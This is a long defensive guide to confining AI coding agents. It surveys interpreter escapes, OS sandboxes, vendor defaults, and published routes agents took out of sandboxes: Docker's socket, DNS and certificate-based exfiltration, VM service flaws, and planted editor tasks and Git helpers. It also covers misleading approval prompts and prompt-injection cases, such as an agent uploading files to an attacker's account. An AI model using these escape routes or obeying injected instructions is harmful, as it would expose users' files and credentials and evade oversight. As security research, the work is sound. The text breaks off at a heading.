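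No checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it would delete a certain file. If one existed, we could give it a program that runs a calculation and deletes the file only after the calculation ends. The checker's answer would then show whether the calculation ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

A checker could avoid the problem by refusing every program it cannot prove harmless. Semantic Kernel's repaired filter does roughly this, and it works because a filter needs little more than comparisons. Data analysis needs loops, functions and outside libraries, so a checker strict enough to be safe would reject much of the code the tool exists to run. A more lenient checker would accept some harmful programs. Even a careful reading of the script would not cover the libraries it loads or any code it fetches while running.

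The developer should therefore ask whether the agent needs a general interpreter. If users only want totals by region and month, a few fixed functions can replace `run_analysis`, and the model then supplies values that the framework can check.

### Restrictions inside a programming language

A framework can run generated code in a modified interpreter that refuses dangerous operations as they arise. Turing's result does not rule this out, because the interpreter does not have to predict what the code will do. But the untrusted code usually shares a process with the framework, so the interpreter has to block every route to the framework's own functions and permissions.

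Hugging Face's smolagents, a framework for agents that act by writing Python, shows how hard this is. Its local interpreter limits which libraries and built-in functions the code can use. An older version of Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* described the interpreter as "designed for security" but "not watertight", and gave the example of a model that fills the disk with images. Researchers soon found ways to take over the host:

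- NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, a record in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes an escape through libraries and functions on the approved list. It affected version 1.14.0, and GitLab lists 1.17.0 as the fixed version.
- JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) reports a second escape, CVE-2025-9959, in versions before 1.21.0. The interpreter did not fully check the special attributes that link Python objects to their types.
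- NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail*, from March 2026, describes another code injection flaw in the same interpreter and attributes it to an incomplete fix for CVE-2025-9959.

Hugging Face's current smolagents documentation, *Python code executors*, states that the local interpreter "is not a security sandbox" and tells developers to use a remote executor for untrusted code. Anyone who chose smolagents because of the older description should check which executor their agent uses.

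JavaScript has a longer history of the same problem. The vm2 library runs untrusted code inside an application's own process and intercepts every interaction between that code and the application. Its developer discontinued it in 2023, but heise online's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* reports a January 2026 update to fix another critical escape. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *VM2 Node.js Library security advisory (AV26-432)* (2026) reports more critical flaws in May, and OSV's *GHSA-cfcw-xp6x-25gj* (2026) records another escape in August with a severity score of 9.8.

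The maintainers of vm2 warn that "new bypasses will likely be discovered in the future". They explain that JavaScript offers too many ways to get from one object to another, such as through an error message or an object's constructor. For code from completely untrusted sources, they recommend stronger isolation, such as a container or virtual machine.

Years of repairs have not produced a secure interpreter in either project, though this does not prove that one is impossible. Each route the repairs miss can expose everything the process can access. WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs, is a more promising approach. WebAssembly code starts without access to files or the network and can call only the functions that the surrounding program supplies. JFrog suggests replacing the local interpreter with smolagents' WebAssembly executor. A bug in the WebAssembly runtime, or an overly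 powerful function supplied to it, could still expose the host, so the process around it should have few permissions.

The operating system therefore needs to confine code that an agent writes and runs. The kernel checks each request for a file or network connection when the program makes it, so disguising the request in the code does not evade the check. For `run_analysis`, this could mean a separate process that can read the sales data and write to one output directory but cannot access the network.

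The framework still has to receive the script's results, which an attacker may have influenced. Smolagents' remote executors exchange data in JSON unless the developer permits Python's pickle format. Loading a pickle can run code, so an attacker could escape the sandbox if the framework loads one from a confined script.

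## Running the agent in a sandbox

Suppose every earlier control has failed. A supplier's spreadsheet has hijacked the sales agent's model, the framework has approved the call, and `run_analysis` has started a Python script that the attacker wrote. The script tries to read the user's private keys and send them to an outside server. In a well-configured sandbox, the kernel returns an error when the script tries to open the key file, and another when it tries to connect to the server. The script can still read and damage whatever the sandbox permits, but nothing else.

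Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 test in which an Anthropic researcher posing as a colleague persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt asked the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. Model-level defences look for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network connections would have stopped the theft.

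### The mechanisms

Some sandboxes restrict which system calls a program can make to the host's kernel. Others put a second kernel between the program and the host, so a flaw in the host's kernel is harder to reach.

| Mechanism | What it blocks | What it still shares with the host | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Files and processes of other accounts | Kernel, network, and files that every account may read | Little slowdown; someone must set permissions on each shared folder |
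| Container | Files, processes and networks outside the container's own view | Kernel and any folder mounted inside | Needs an image containing the agent's tools |
| seccomp (Linux) | Chosen system calls | Kernel, and everything the remaining calls can reach | Little slowdown; a strict list breaks some programs |
| Landlock (Linux) | File access outside listed directories; some network access on newer kernels | Kernel, and resources its rules do not cover | Little slowdown; features depend on the kernel version |
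| Seatbelt (macOS) | Files, connections and system services that a profile does not permit | Kernel and the permitted services | Little slowdown; strict profiles take long to write |
| gVisor | Most direct contact with the host's kernel, by handling system calls in a substitute kernel | Host kernel, through a smaller set of calls; mounted folders | Slower file and network operations; some programs fail |
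| MicroVM (a small virtual machine) | Direct contact with the host's kernel | Hardware, the software that runs virtual machines, and mounted folders | Start-up time and memory |
| WebAssembly | Everything except functions the surrounding program supplies | The runtime's process and the supplied functions | Programs need a WebAssembly version, and many libraries lack one |

Products usually combine several of these. Seccomp can block network calls, but it cannot check which file a path leads to, so another tool has to restrict file access. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that Codex used Landlock for this on Linux. Codex now normally uses bubblewrap, a program that builds a container-like environment without administrator rights, and keeps Landlock as a fallback. On Windows, its stronger mode combines separate accounts that have few permissions with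 firewall rules.

On macOS, most coding agents use Seatbelt, although Apple years ago deprecated the command that applies Seatbelt profiles. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, also considered Apple's App Sandbox, but using it would have required signing every program the agent might run.

Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1*, argues that sharing a kernel with the agent is the wrong design, because the agent controls a real process on the user's machine. The argument is strongest for servers that run code for many customers, where one kernel flaw could expose all of them. Anthropic runs code for its claude.ai chat service in gVisor for a similar reason. On a single user's laptop, the published escapes mostly exploited permissions that somebody had left open, and some would still have worked against a stronger mechanism with the same permissions.

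### Configuring the boundary

A developer should start by denying everything, then add what the task needs. For the script that `run_analysis` starts, the finished policy might look like this:

```
default:         deny
read:            /Users/ana/sales/data, Python and its libraries
write:           /Users/ana/sales/output
programs:        Python
network:         none
credentials:     none
local services:  none
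```

**Files.** The script can read the sales data but not the `.env` file in the directory above it. Many products permit reading across the whole disk, so a user who wants this policy has to deny access to the home directory and then allow access to the project. When a rule uses a pattern such as `**/*.env`, Codex on Linux finds the matching files before the sandbox starts, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*, so the rule may not cover a password file that appears later.

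Programs that the script starts should inherit its restrictions. A short list of permitted programs blocks some easy attacks, but it protects less than the other settings because Python alone can read, alter or delete anything the file rules allow.

**Network destinations.** An agent that downloads packages may need internet access only briefly. In Codex's cloud version, a set-up phase can download packages, and the agent then works offline unless the user enables internet access. If the agent needs a connection throughout, the developer should list the individual hosts it can reach. OpenAI does this for its own use of Codex and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

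The rules also have to cover the domain name system (DNS), which translates host names into addresses. A program can hide data in the names it looks up, and the lookup carries that data to whoever runs the domain. The cloud company Vercel warns in its *Sandbox firewall* documentation that a policy listing only address ranges leaves DNS open. The owner of a permitted name can also point it at an internal service's address. Codex therefore blocks names that resolve to private addresses, though OpenAI says this check reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

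**Credentials.** Any program in the sandbox can copy a key stored there, and a thief can keep using the copy after the sandbox closes. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) explains how Vercel avoids this. Code in the sandbox sends each request without a key through a proxy on the host, which adds the key only if the request is going to the right service. The proxy can also check the type of request. While it runs, a hijacked agent can still misuse the service, but it can't steal the key.

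Programs on the same machine often communicate through Unix sockets, which are connection points that appear as files. Some belong to services with far more authority than the agent, so the sandbox policy should block all Unix sockets by default and allow individual exceptions.

Whoever sets up the sandbox should then test the finished policy. Anthropic's standalone sandbox program starts with only its built-in limits if its default settings file is missing, so a successful start does not prove that the user's settings loaded. A short script run inside the sandbox can try to write to the home directory, read a protected file, contact an unlisted host and open a local socket. All four attempts should fail, and a permitted write should succeed. Codex has a command that runs any program under its sandbox, so this test does not require a model.

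### Around the commands or around the agent

A sandbox can contain the whole agent or only the commands it starts. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. File tools run in the agent's own process, where Claude Code's permission rules control them. MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points in a session) run on the host without restriction.

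Confining the whole agent protects against mistakes in the framework. If the operating system kernel had confined the process running Semantic Kernel's download helper, the helper could not have written outside the permitted directories. Confinement would also have limited what an attacker could do with a flaw in a PDF parser or a saved-session loader.

Running the whole agent inside the sandbox also removes a component that can grant exceptions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can cause a command to run outside. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so no outside process could make an exception.

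However, the agent needs more access than most of its commands. Claude Code, for example, has to contact its model provider and write to its settings directory. If there is only a single sandbox around the agent, every script it starts gets that access too. A single sandbox also does not separate people who share an agent, as Pirch and colleagues found when they tested NemoClaw's container.

Running the agent in a virtual machine can also make it less reliable. When Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, the agent inside could not respond or help diagnose the fault. Anthropic moved the agent's loop back to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. It considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still confines the code. But the loop now runs with the host's permissions, so the virtual machine no longer limits the damage from a flaw in the loop itself.

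An unattended agent is best protected by one sandbox around the whole agent and a tighter one around each command, but nesting them can cause problems. For example, inside an unprivileged container, Claude Code's command sandbox needs a compatibility mode that Anthropic says considerably weakens it, so the container has to provide most of the protection.

### What three coding agents do by default

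The makers of Codex, Claude Code and Cursor describe similar file limits, but the sandboxes do not all start the same way. The details below come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* and Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* (the Cursor 2.0 announcement).

| | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On by default | Off until the user enables it | On by default for supported models |
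| Commands can read | Whole disk, unless a rule denies it | Whole disk except denied directories | Whole disk except files on Cursor's ignore list |
| Commands can write | Workspace and temporary directories; `.git` and some settings are read-only | Current directory and those below it | Workspace and `/tmp` |
| Network | Off | Only domains that the user or settings permit | Off |

The network setting is unusually important because commands have such broad read access. While the network is off, a hijacked command may read a private key but cannot send it anywhere directly. If a user of Codex's `workspace-write` mode turns on the network without also enabling its filtering proxy, commands can contact any public host. Even if the user only meant to install a package, a hijacked command can then send out any file it can read.

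If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, for example because a package is missing, Claude Code by default displays a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. An organisation can set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to prevent commands from running unsandboxed in this case. It can also set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, which prevents Claude from asking to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. Codex does not run a command under a policy that the operating system cannot enforce.

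Defaults change with new versions. Cursor added network allowlists in version 2.5, including some built-in entries that a user should check.

### A profile that allows by default

Lisichkin found that the Seatbelt profile in Google's Antigravity allowed every operation except those on a list, and the list omitted mounting file systems. macOS normally labels files that a sandboxed program creates, and its application launcher won't run files with that label. By mounting a file system, sandboxed code could avoid the label and have the launcher start a program outside the sandbox.

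Apple had fixed a similar flaw in macOS in 2023, but the fix did not help here because the profile still permitted the operations involved. Forbidding this kind of mount would block the known route, but a profile that allows operations by default has the same weakness as a denylist of commands. A profile that denies by default avoids this weakness, although Lisichkin warns that developers may spend a week tracking down the legitimate operations it breaks.

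The attack worked in version 1.15.8 with the terminal sandbox on, commands set to run without approval, and Secure Mode off. Secure Mode is on by default, so many users were not exposed. Cohen and colleagues report that Google accepted the flaw as valid but lowered its rating because it was hard to exploit.

### A privileged service within reach

Codex, Cursor and Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, all used sandbox profiles that denied access by default. Lisichkin's *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2* shows how commands could still escape all three through Docker Desktop, a common program for running containers. Docker's background service can reach the user's home directory, and other programs control it through a Unix socket. With network access on, each sandbox let the agent's commands use that socket. A command could then make Docker start a privileged container that could read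 and change the user's files.

The kernel enforced the profiles correctly throughout. They applied to the agent's processes, and Docker's service was not one of them.

The three makers responded differently:

- Cursor rated the flaw as high severity and released a fix.
- OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid a bounty, but declined to request a CVE identifier because the attack depended on the user's configuration. It said that its current permissions model denies Unix sockets unless the user lists them.
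- The Gemini CLI team said its documentation already described the risk.

Codex keeps the network off by default, so OpenAI is right that default sessions were safe. But a person who turns on the network to download a package does not knowingly give the agent access to their home directory. Blocking sockets separately from internet access, as OpenAI describes, makes granting that access an explicit choice.

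Claude Code users can open the same route with a setting that allows access to Docker's socket, which Anthropic warns effectively gives access to the host. Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and Anthropic's documentation suggests running Docker commands outside it, where only the ordinary permission rules protect the host. On Linux, Anthropic lists the filter that blocks Unix sockets as an optional installation, so users should check that it is installed.

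### A network filter that trusts the wrong evidence

Most traffic is encrypted, so a network filter often has to allow or block a connection using only the unencrypted parts. Vercel's firewall uses the server name that a program sends unencrypted at the start of a connection. The program can put a different name inside the encrypted request, and if both sites share the same infrastructure, the request may reach a forbidden site. Vercel and Anthropic both document this limitation. A proxy can fix it by decrypting the traffic and checking or rewriting the destination inside.

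In October 2026, the security company AIR disclosed another way around Vercel's filter. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that code in the sandbox could send a specially crafted certificate to an approved server. While processing the certificate, that server contacted the attacker's server and passed on data from the sandbox. The filter allowed this because it checked only which server the sandbox connected to, not where that server sent the data. In July 2026, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents likewise reached Hugging Face through a service that made requests on their behalf.

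AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but could not rule it out. By 13 October, Vercel had told AIR that it needed time to develop a patch. Vercel's `deny-all` setting avoids the problem because it leaves no approved server to carry the data, but an agent that needs to reach a model or database over the network cannot use it. Vercel's default setting allows unrestricted access to the public internet.

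According to VPNCentral's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code*, Claude Code's filter and the operating system could interpret the same host name differently, so the filter could approve one host while the system connected to another. The flaw affected versions 2.0.24 to 2.1.89. A filter can avoid this mismatch by rejecting malformed names and making the connection itself, using exactly the name it checked.

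### Virtual machines and what connects them to the host

A virtual machine needs a connection to the host, at least to receive commands and return files. On Windows, a background service passes commands into Claude Cowork's virtual machine and accepts them only from programs that Anthropic has signed. The security company Armadin ran its own code inside Anthropic's signed application, so the service accepted commands from that code.

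SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that the service then accepted two settings without checking them. One let a command run as any user of the virtual machine, including the administrator, and the other replaced the list of permitted domains. Together they gave Armadin control of the virtual machine and unrestricted network access. The service should have set both itself instead of accepting them from the program that sent the command.

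Armadin reported the attack on 20 March 2026. Four days later Anthropic replied that it did not qualify as a security issue, because an attacker must already be able to run code on the host. That is a strong answer for the attacker in this report, who can only supply text or files. Someone who already runs code as the user can read the user's files without using Cowork.

An attacker who can already run code on the host may still gain something by getting into the virtual machine. Anthropic acknowledges that security software on the host cannot see inside it, so an intruder could hide there. Flaws that require this access can also still appear in public catalogues. Rapid7, a security company, lists CVE-2026-7574, a flaw in Cowork on macOS that also requires an attacker to run code on the host first. Cowork did not verify the contents of its virtual machine's disk image before starting it.

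SharedRoot, a flaw that Accomplish AI disclosed in July 2026, is more relevant to a hijacked agent because the attack starts inside the virtual machine. Cowork on the Mac ran a Linux kernel with a known flaw, CVE-2026-46331, which let the agent become administrator of the virtual machine. Techzine reports that the virtual machine also had a writable connection to the Mac's file system, so the agent could then reach files outside its assigned folder. The limit to that folder apparently depended on the kernel the agent had taken over. If the host shared only the assigned folder, the limit would hold even after the agent took over the kernel.

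Anthropic has since made Cowork run in the cloud by default. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* describes this as a partial remedy because people who still run it locally have to tighten their own settings.

### Misuse of permitted access

A sandbox cannot distinguish between an agent using its permissions for the user and one using them for an attacker. Anthropic learned this from another report about Cowork. Cowork's network filter had to allow traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product cannot work without them. An attacker placed a file in the workspace containing hidden instructions and the key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The filter allowed the upload because it was going to an approved domain.

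Anthropic now runs a proxy that accepts requests to its servers only if they carry the session's token, so an attacker's key no longer works. It also recommends treating each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that domain. Some default allowlists are broad by that standard. Docker's sandbox product, for example, permits `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides AI models.

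Checking the account prevents this kind of data leak only when the attacker needs a different account. If the sales agent may send email, a hijacked model can send the customer list from the user's own account, with a valid credential, through an approved mail server. To prevent this, the mail tool or a proxy must enforce a rule about recipients or content. The model's provider also receives whatever the agent reads, with or without a sandbox.

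The same limit applies to files. Cowork can mount a folder so that the agent can write files but not delete them. This prevents some accidents, but the agent can still write false figures in a report.

Splitting the work between processes can help. The process that reads the customer list can run without network access, and another that fetches exchange rates can run without access to the list. If the first process needs a rate, the framework can pass it a single number. This doesn't work when one step needs both the private data and an outside destination, such as when the agent emails each customer an invoice.

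## Files the agent writes that other programs later run

A sandbox limits an agent's programs only while they run, but the files those programs write stay on the disk. Editors, version-control tools and build systems run commands from some project files. If one of these tools runs outside the sandbox, an agent can cause code to run with the user's full permissions without breaking any restriction.

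Cohen and colleagues divide a sandbox's boundary into three layers: what the agent can run, which files it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files. Most sandboxes cover only the first two.

### From a task file to a running program

Editors based on Visual Studio Code keep a project's routine commands, called tasks, in `.vscode/tasks.json`. A developer can set a task to run whenever the editor opens the project's folder. For example, a user might ask a sandboxed coding agent to add a task that writes "project opened" to a log in the user's home directory.

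1. The agent asks to write `.vscode/tasks.json`. The file is inside the workspace, so the path check and the kernel both allow it.
2. Nothing runs yet. If the agent tried the command itself, the kernel would refuse, because the home directory is outside the sandbox.
3. The session ends, and the sandbox closes.
4. The next morning, the user opens the folder. The editor reads the file and, if its settings permit automatic tasks, starts the command.
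5. The editor runs with the user's permissions, and so does any program it starts. The log appears in the home directory.

The path check and the sandbox worked correctly, but neither applies to the editor. *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026) demonstrated that a hijacked agent could plant a harmful command in the same way in Google's Antigravity with Secure Mode on. Antigravity's file tools refused to write to `.git` and several sensitive paths under `.vscode`, but they allowed writes to the task file. The agent could also write the settings file that permits automatic tasks, so the editor never asked the user.

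### Pillar's seven findings

Pillar Security published this flaw and six others on 20 July 2026, in the same series as the Docker and Git findings described earlier. Cohen and colleagues group the seven flaws into four failure modes: sandbox rules that list only what is forbidden, project configuration that is really code, allowlists that approve commands by name, and privileged local services outside the sandbox.

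| Finding | Product | Failure mode | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox profile that allows by default | Antigravity | Forbidden list | Google accepted it as valid but lowered its rating |
| Docker's socket | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Local service | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI paid a bounty but requested no CVE; the Gemini CLI team called it documented |
| Approved Git command | Codex | Command name | OpenAI fixed it in 0.95.0 and paid a bounty |
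| Agent hook | Cursor | Configuration as code | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Virtual environment | Cursor | Configuration as code | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Repository metadata | Cursor | Configuration as code | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Editor task | Antigravity | Configuration as code | Google accepted it as valid but lowered its rating |

The hook flaw came from a compatibility feature that let Cursor accept hooks in Claude Code's format, including from a settings file in the workspace. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, found that the agent could write such a hook and that Cursor ran it outside the sandbox when the agent's turn ended. He argues that developers easily treat another product's settings as harmless project data and focus on protecting their own product's directory.

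A virtual environment is a directory that holds a Python interpreter and the libraries for one project. Cursor includes a Microsoft extension that finds these directories and runs each interpreter to learn its version. *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* (Lisichkin, 2026) showed that Cursor's agent could replace the interpreter with another program, which the extension then ran outside the sandbox.

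The last Cursor flaw involved Git's metadata directory, which stores a repository's history and settings. One setting names a helper program that Git runs to find which files have changed. An agent could create a repository with this setting. Cohen (2026) found in *Git directories do not have to be called .git* that Cursor's Git extension would discover the repository and check its status, which made Git run the helper.

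Google called the two findings that affected it difficult to exploit because an attacker would need to deceive the user or rely on the user trusting a repository that contains hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch either one. Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned repository is an everyday risk for users of these tools.

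Pillar has the better argument about the editor task. Developers often download repositories without reading them in full, and the only other step is reopening the project, which they do anyway. The comparable flaws in Cursor received high severity scores, 8.5 for the hook in NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026) and 7.7 for the virtual environment in NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026).

Pillar sells a product that monitors developers' computers for this kind of flaw, so it benefits if buyers think sandboxes are inadequate. But Cursor's fixes support Pillar's findings about Cursor, and other researchers have found the same pattern in products Pillar did not cover. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) reported in *Caught in the Hook* that hooks and MCP server settings in a project's files could run commands in Claude Code when a user opened an untrusted repository. In September 2026, Francisco Rosales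 of Manifold Security published GitSpawn, a set of eight flaws in seven coding agents, with each flaw involving Git's helper setting. The security company Grith reports that four of the eight had no patch at the time.

### Why a list of forbidden names is incomplete

A rule that forbids an agent to write certain files can miss those files when they are stored under a different path. PolicyLayer's *Cursor Sandbox Escape via Git Hooks* says that Cursor 2.5 restricted writes to configuration paths under `.git` after an earlier flaw let an agent plant a Git hook. But Git lets users keep its metadata in a directory with any name, and Cohen later found that Cursor's sandbox protected only the usual one.

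Commey explains that Git treats a directory as a metadata directory, whatever its name, if it contains a file called `HEAD` and two directories called `objects` and `refs`. Cursor's search for virtual environments also did not depend on the directory's name. It looked up to two levels below the workspace's root for any of four arrangements of files. Lisichkin triggered it from directories called `data_cache` and `build_output`, which a rule against writing to `.venv` would not have covered.

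Commey's ZTAC system therefore protects the files that make a directory executable. Its rules cover any file called `HEAD`, the `pyvenv.cfg` file that marks a virtual environment, and any interpreter at `bin/python`. The last rule alone covers all four arrangements in Cursor's search, since each includes an interpreter there. But whoever writes such rules must know which files every program looks for. Windows, for example, keeps the interpreter in a different directory, which would need another rule.

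An agent can also write a file under an unprotected path and then rename the path to a protected one. In an earlier version of ZTAC, a script could write an automated build workflow in a directory called `ci` and then rename the directory to `.github`, where GitHub looks for workflows. The rule protected files inside `.github` but not the directory's own name. ZTAC now stops scripts from creating, renaming or removing any directory named in a restrictive rule.

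An allowlist of writable paths would have stopped the Antigravity attack, because nobody would have listed the task file. Lisichkin prefers an allowlist to a list of forbidden paths but warns that it would interrupt real work within a week. He argues that no list can fully solve the problem while an editor automatically runs configuration that an agent wrote. A list alone is indeed not enough, because an agent needs to create new files and nobody can predict which of them a future extension will execute. A list is still worth having, because users can often change the agent's permissions today but have to wait for the editor's maker to change the editor.

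### Controls and what they cost

**ZTAC protects files that trigger execution** by requiring approval before the agent writes editor settings, agent settings, shell scripts, build workflows or the marker files above. If a script tries to write one of them, the kernel blocks it, since a running script cannot wait for approval. These files also have ordinary uses, so the protection can block legitimate work. In Commey's tests, 3 of 46 routine operations failed, including creating a virtual environment. The rules are also harder to enforce on Linux, because Landlock cannot exclude individual files from a directory it allows. Commey suggests giving programs a view of the workspace that omits the protected files, but has not built one.

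The framework or file system can **record which files the agent wrote** by storing each file's path and a hash, a short value computed from the contents that changes if the contents change. Before an editor runs a project file, it can compute the hash again and compare it with the record. If the two match, the agent wrote the current version, and the editor asks the user or refuses to run it. ZTAC already keeps such a record, but uses it to let an agent read back its own files without approval.

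Pillar's product records which files an agent wrote, which program outside the sandbox read them, and whether execution followed. Its advantage over a list of dangerous file names is that nobody has to know the names in advance. But Cohen and colleagues give no detection rates or false-alarm figures, and recording an execution does not prevent it.

A record of the files the agent wrote also has gaps. Shell commands bypass the framework's file tool, so the record is better kept in the file system. Once a user edits one of the agent's files, its hash no longer matches the record, although the agent's command may still be in the file. The record doesn't mark hostile files that came with a downloaded project either. Cohen and colleagues recommend distinguishing three origins (the user, the repository and the agent), which would cover these files if the editor treated the last two origins as untrusted.

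Cohen calls **running helper programs under the agent's restrictions** the stronger fix for hooks, because a command would then face the same limits whether the agent ran it directly or left it in a settings file. This can break legitimate helpers, such as a hook that signs each saved change using a private key that the sandbox should withhold. Usually only the editor's maker can add this control, but a user can get much of the benefit by running the editor inside the same virtual machine as the agent.

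**Turning off automatic discovery** keeps the Python extension from running a planted interpreter until somebody selects it, but the user then has to choose the interpreter by hand. A tool can also switch off Git's helper setting each time it calls Git, as Claude Code does. Grith tested one hostile repository and found that this blocked the helper, while a commonly recommended Git safety setting from 2022 did not. Switching the helper off can slow Git in large projects, because Git then has to scan every file.

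Codex had not switched the setting off when it collected information about repositories, so a repository's helper could run outside the sandbox without approval, according to *CVE-2026-19592*, an entry from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, CERT.hr. An ordinary Git download does not include the setting, so the attacker would have to deliver the repository another way, such as in an archive.

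Git can start other helpers too. The security company Backslash Security describes a separate Codex flaw, patched in version 0.136.0, in which the command for viewing changes ran programs specified in the repository. ZTAC sets 14 Git settings to fixed values on every call, but a repository can define filter programs under any name, so no predetermined list of settings can disable them all. ZTAC relies on the kernel to stop these filters. Disabling helpers can also break ordinary work, as when Commey's first attempt to disable one type made Git fail whenever it tried to show a change to a text file.

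**The user can review changes before they leave an isolated copy.** The agent works on a copy of the project in a container or virtual machine, and no program on the host opens that copy. When the agent finishes, the user reviews the changes and applies them to the real project. This protects against helper programs nobody has thought of, because none of them opens a file before the user has reviewed it. This approach takes time and, like YoloFS's staging area, depends on the user recognising a harmful change.

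Copying the agent's whole folder out of the sandbox would also copy Git's metadata, including the repository's settings and hooks, and any files Git is set to ignore. A patch, a text file listing the changes to tracked files, leaves these out. The user should create the patch inside the sandbox, because running Git on the agent's copy from the host would apply any settings the agent had left there.

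### A checklist for an ordinary project

Take a small Python web application. Its developer keeps it in Git, opens it in an editor based on Visual Studio Code, and tests it on GitHub's servers after each upload. The first job is to list the programs outside the sandbox that read the project, and what makes each of them run code:

| Files | What runs them, and when | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
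| Everything in `.vscode` | The editor, when the folder opens | Require approval to write; turn off automatic tasks |
| Everything in `.claude` and `.cursor` | The coding agent's hooks, for example when a turn ends | Require approval to write; run hooks in the sandbox |
| `.git`, and any file called `HEAD` | Git, including the editor's background checks | Let only Git write to `.git`; require approval for a new `HEAD` elsewhere |
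| `pyvenv.cfg` and `bin/python` | The Python extension, when it searches for interpreters | Keep the virtual environment outside the workspace, where the agent cannot write |
| `.github/workflows` | GitHub's servers, after an upload | Require approval to write; review before uploading |
| Application code, tests and build files | The developer, at the next test or build | Let the agent write them; run tests and builds in the sandbox |

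The last row covers most of the project. Protecting configuration files is of little use if the developer then tests the agent's code with full permissions.

Before relying on these rules, the developer should deal with what is already on the machine:

1. Update the tools. On a Mac, Cursor needs to be at version 3.1.2 or later to include the fixes for hooks, repository metadata and virtual environments.
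2. Inspect the existing files in the table. The security company SentinelOne recommends checking virtual environments for altered interpreters. Deleting the environment and rebuilding it outside the workspace is usually easier.
3. Find out where the editor gets its helper programs. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* reports that Cursor on Windows looked for Git in several places, including the project itself, and would run a program with the right name from the project's main folder. Helpers should come from fixed locations that the agent cannot write to.
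4. Test the write rules with the harmless logging task from earlier. Try to create the task file through the agent's file tool, then from a script, and then with the directory's name in capitals. If any attempt succeeds without approval, reopen the project and see whether the log appears in the home directory.

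## Asking a person to approve an action

Many of the controls described so far, from write rules for editor settings to lists of network hosts, fall back on asking the user. An approval prompt makes the framework wait until a person accepts or refuses a tool call. This helps when the right action depends on what the user wants. For example, the user knows whether a customer list should go to a new accountant, which can't be determined from a path rule.

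Pausing for approval is a structural control because the framework waits for the person's decision regardless of what the model proposes. But the quality of that decision depends on the person's judgement, and approval does not limit what the action can do once it runs. Anthropic warns that in Claude Code, a shell command the user has approved can still write anywhere the user's account can.

An approval prompt protects the user only if it shows the action's real effect and the framework then carries out that same action. The agent must also be unable to answer the prompt. When Commey removed the sandbox around the agent in his ZTAC system, the agent could edit the stored approvals and approve its own commit.

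### When the prompt shows the wrong file

*GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, describes how six coding assistants wrote to files outside the workspace. Wiz built a project in which `project_settings.json` looked like a settings file but was a symbolic link to a sensitive file in the user's home directory, such as the list of keys that can log in to the machine. The project included instructions for the agent to update the settings. An agent that followed them changed the sensitive file instead, which could give an attacker remote access.

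| Product | What the user saw | Maker's response by 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A question naming the link, before the write | Rejected the report; newer versions show a warning |
| Cursor | A proposed change to the link, before the write | Fixed in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | A question naming the link, before the write | Fixed in May |
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the write | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
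| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the write | Acknowledged the report; no fix announced |
| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged the report; no fix announced |

A truthful file name would have helped only users of the first three products. The other three needed to ask before writing.

In Claude Code and Amazon Q, the model's reasoning identified the link, but Claude Code's approval prompt still showed only the link's name. The framework should not depend on the model to warn the user, because an attacker who hijacks the model can control how it describes an action. Wiz recommends that the framework resolve the link before asking for approval and warn the user if the real target is outside the workspace.

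Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested how much it matters who writes the approval prompt. In one case, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the hijacked agent added a hidden copy to another address. Fifteen language models played the approver. All 15 approved the email when they read the agent's own description, which omitted the copy, but refused when trusted code listed the recipients from the actual call.

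Across all the attacks in this test, the trusted prompt raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. The approvers were all models, so these figures do not predict how often a busy user would spot the extra address, though any approver can spot it only if the prompt includes it.

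### Whether trusting a repository settles the matter

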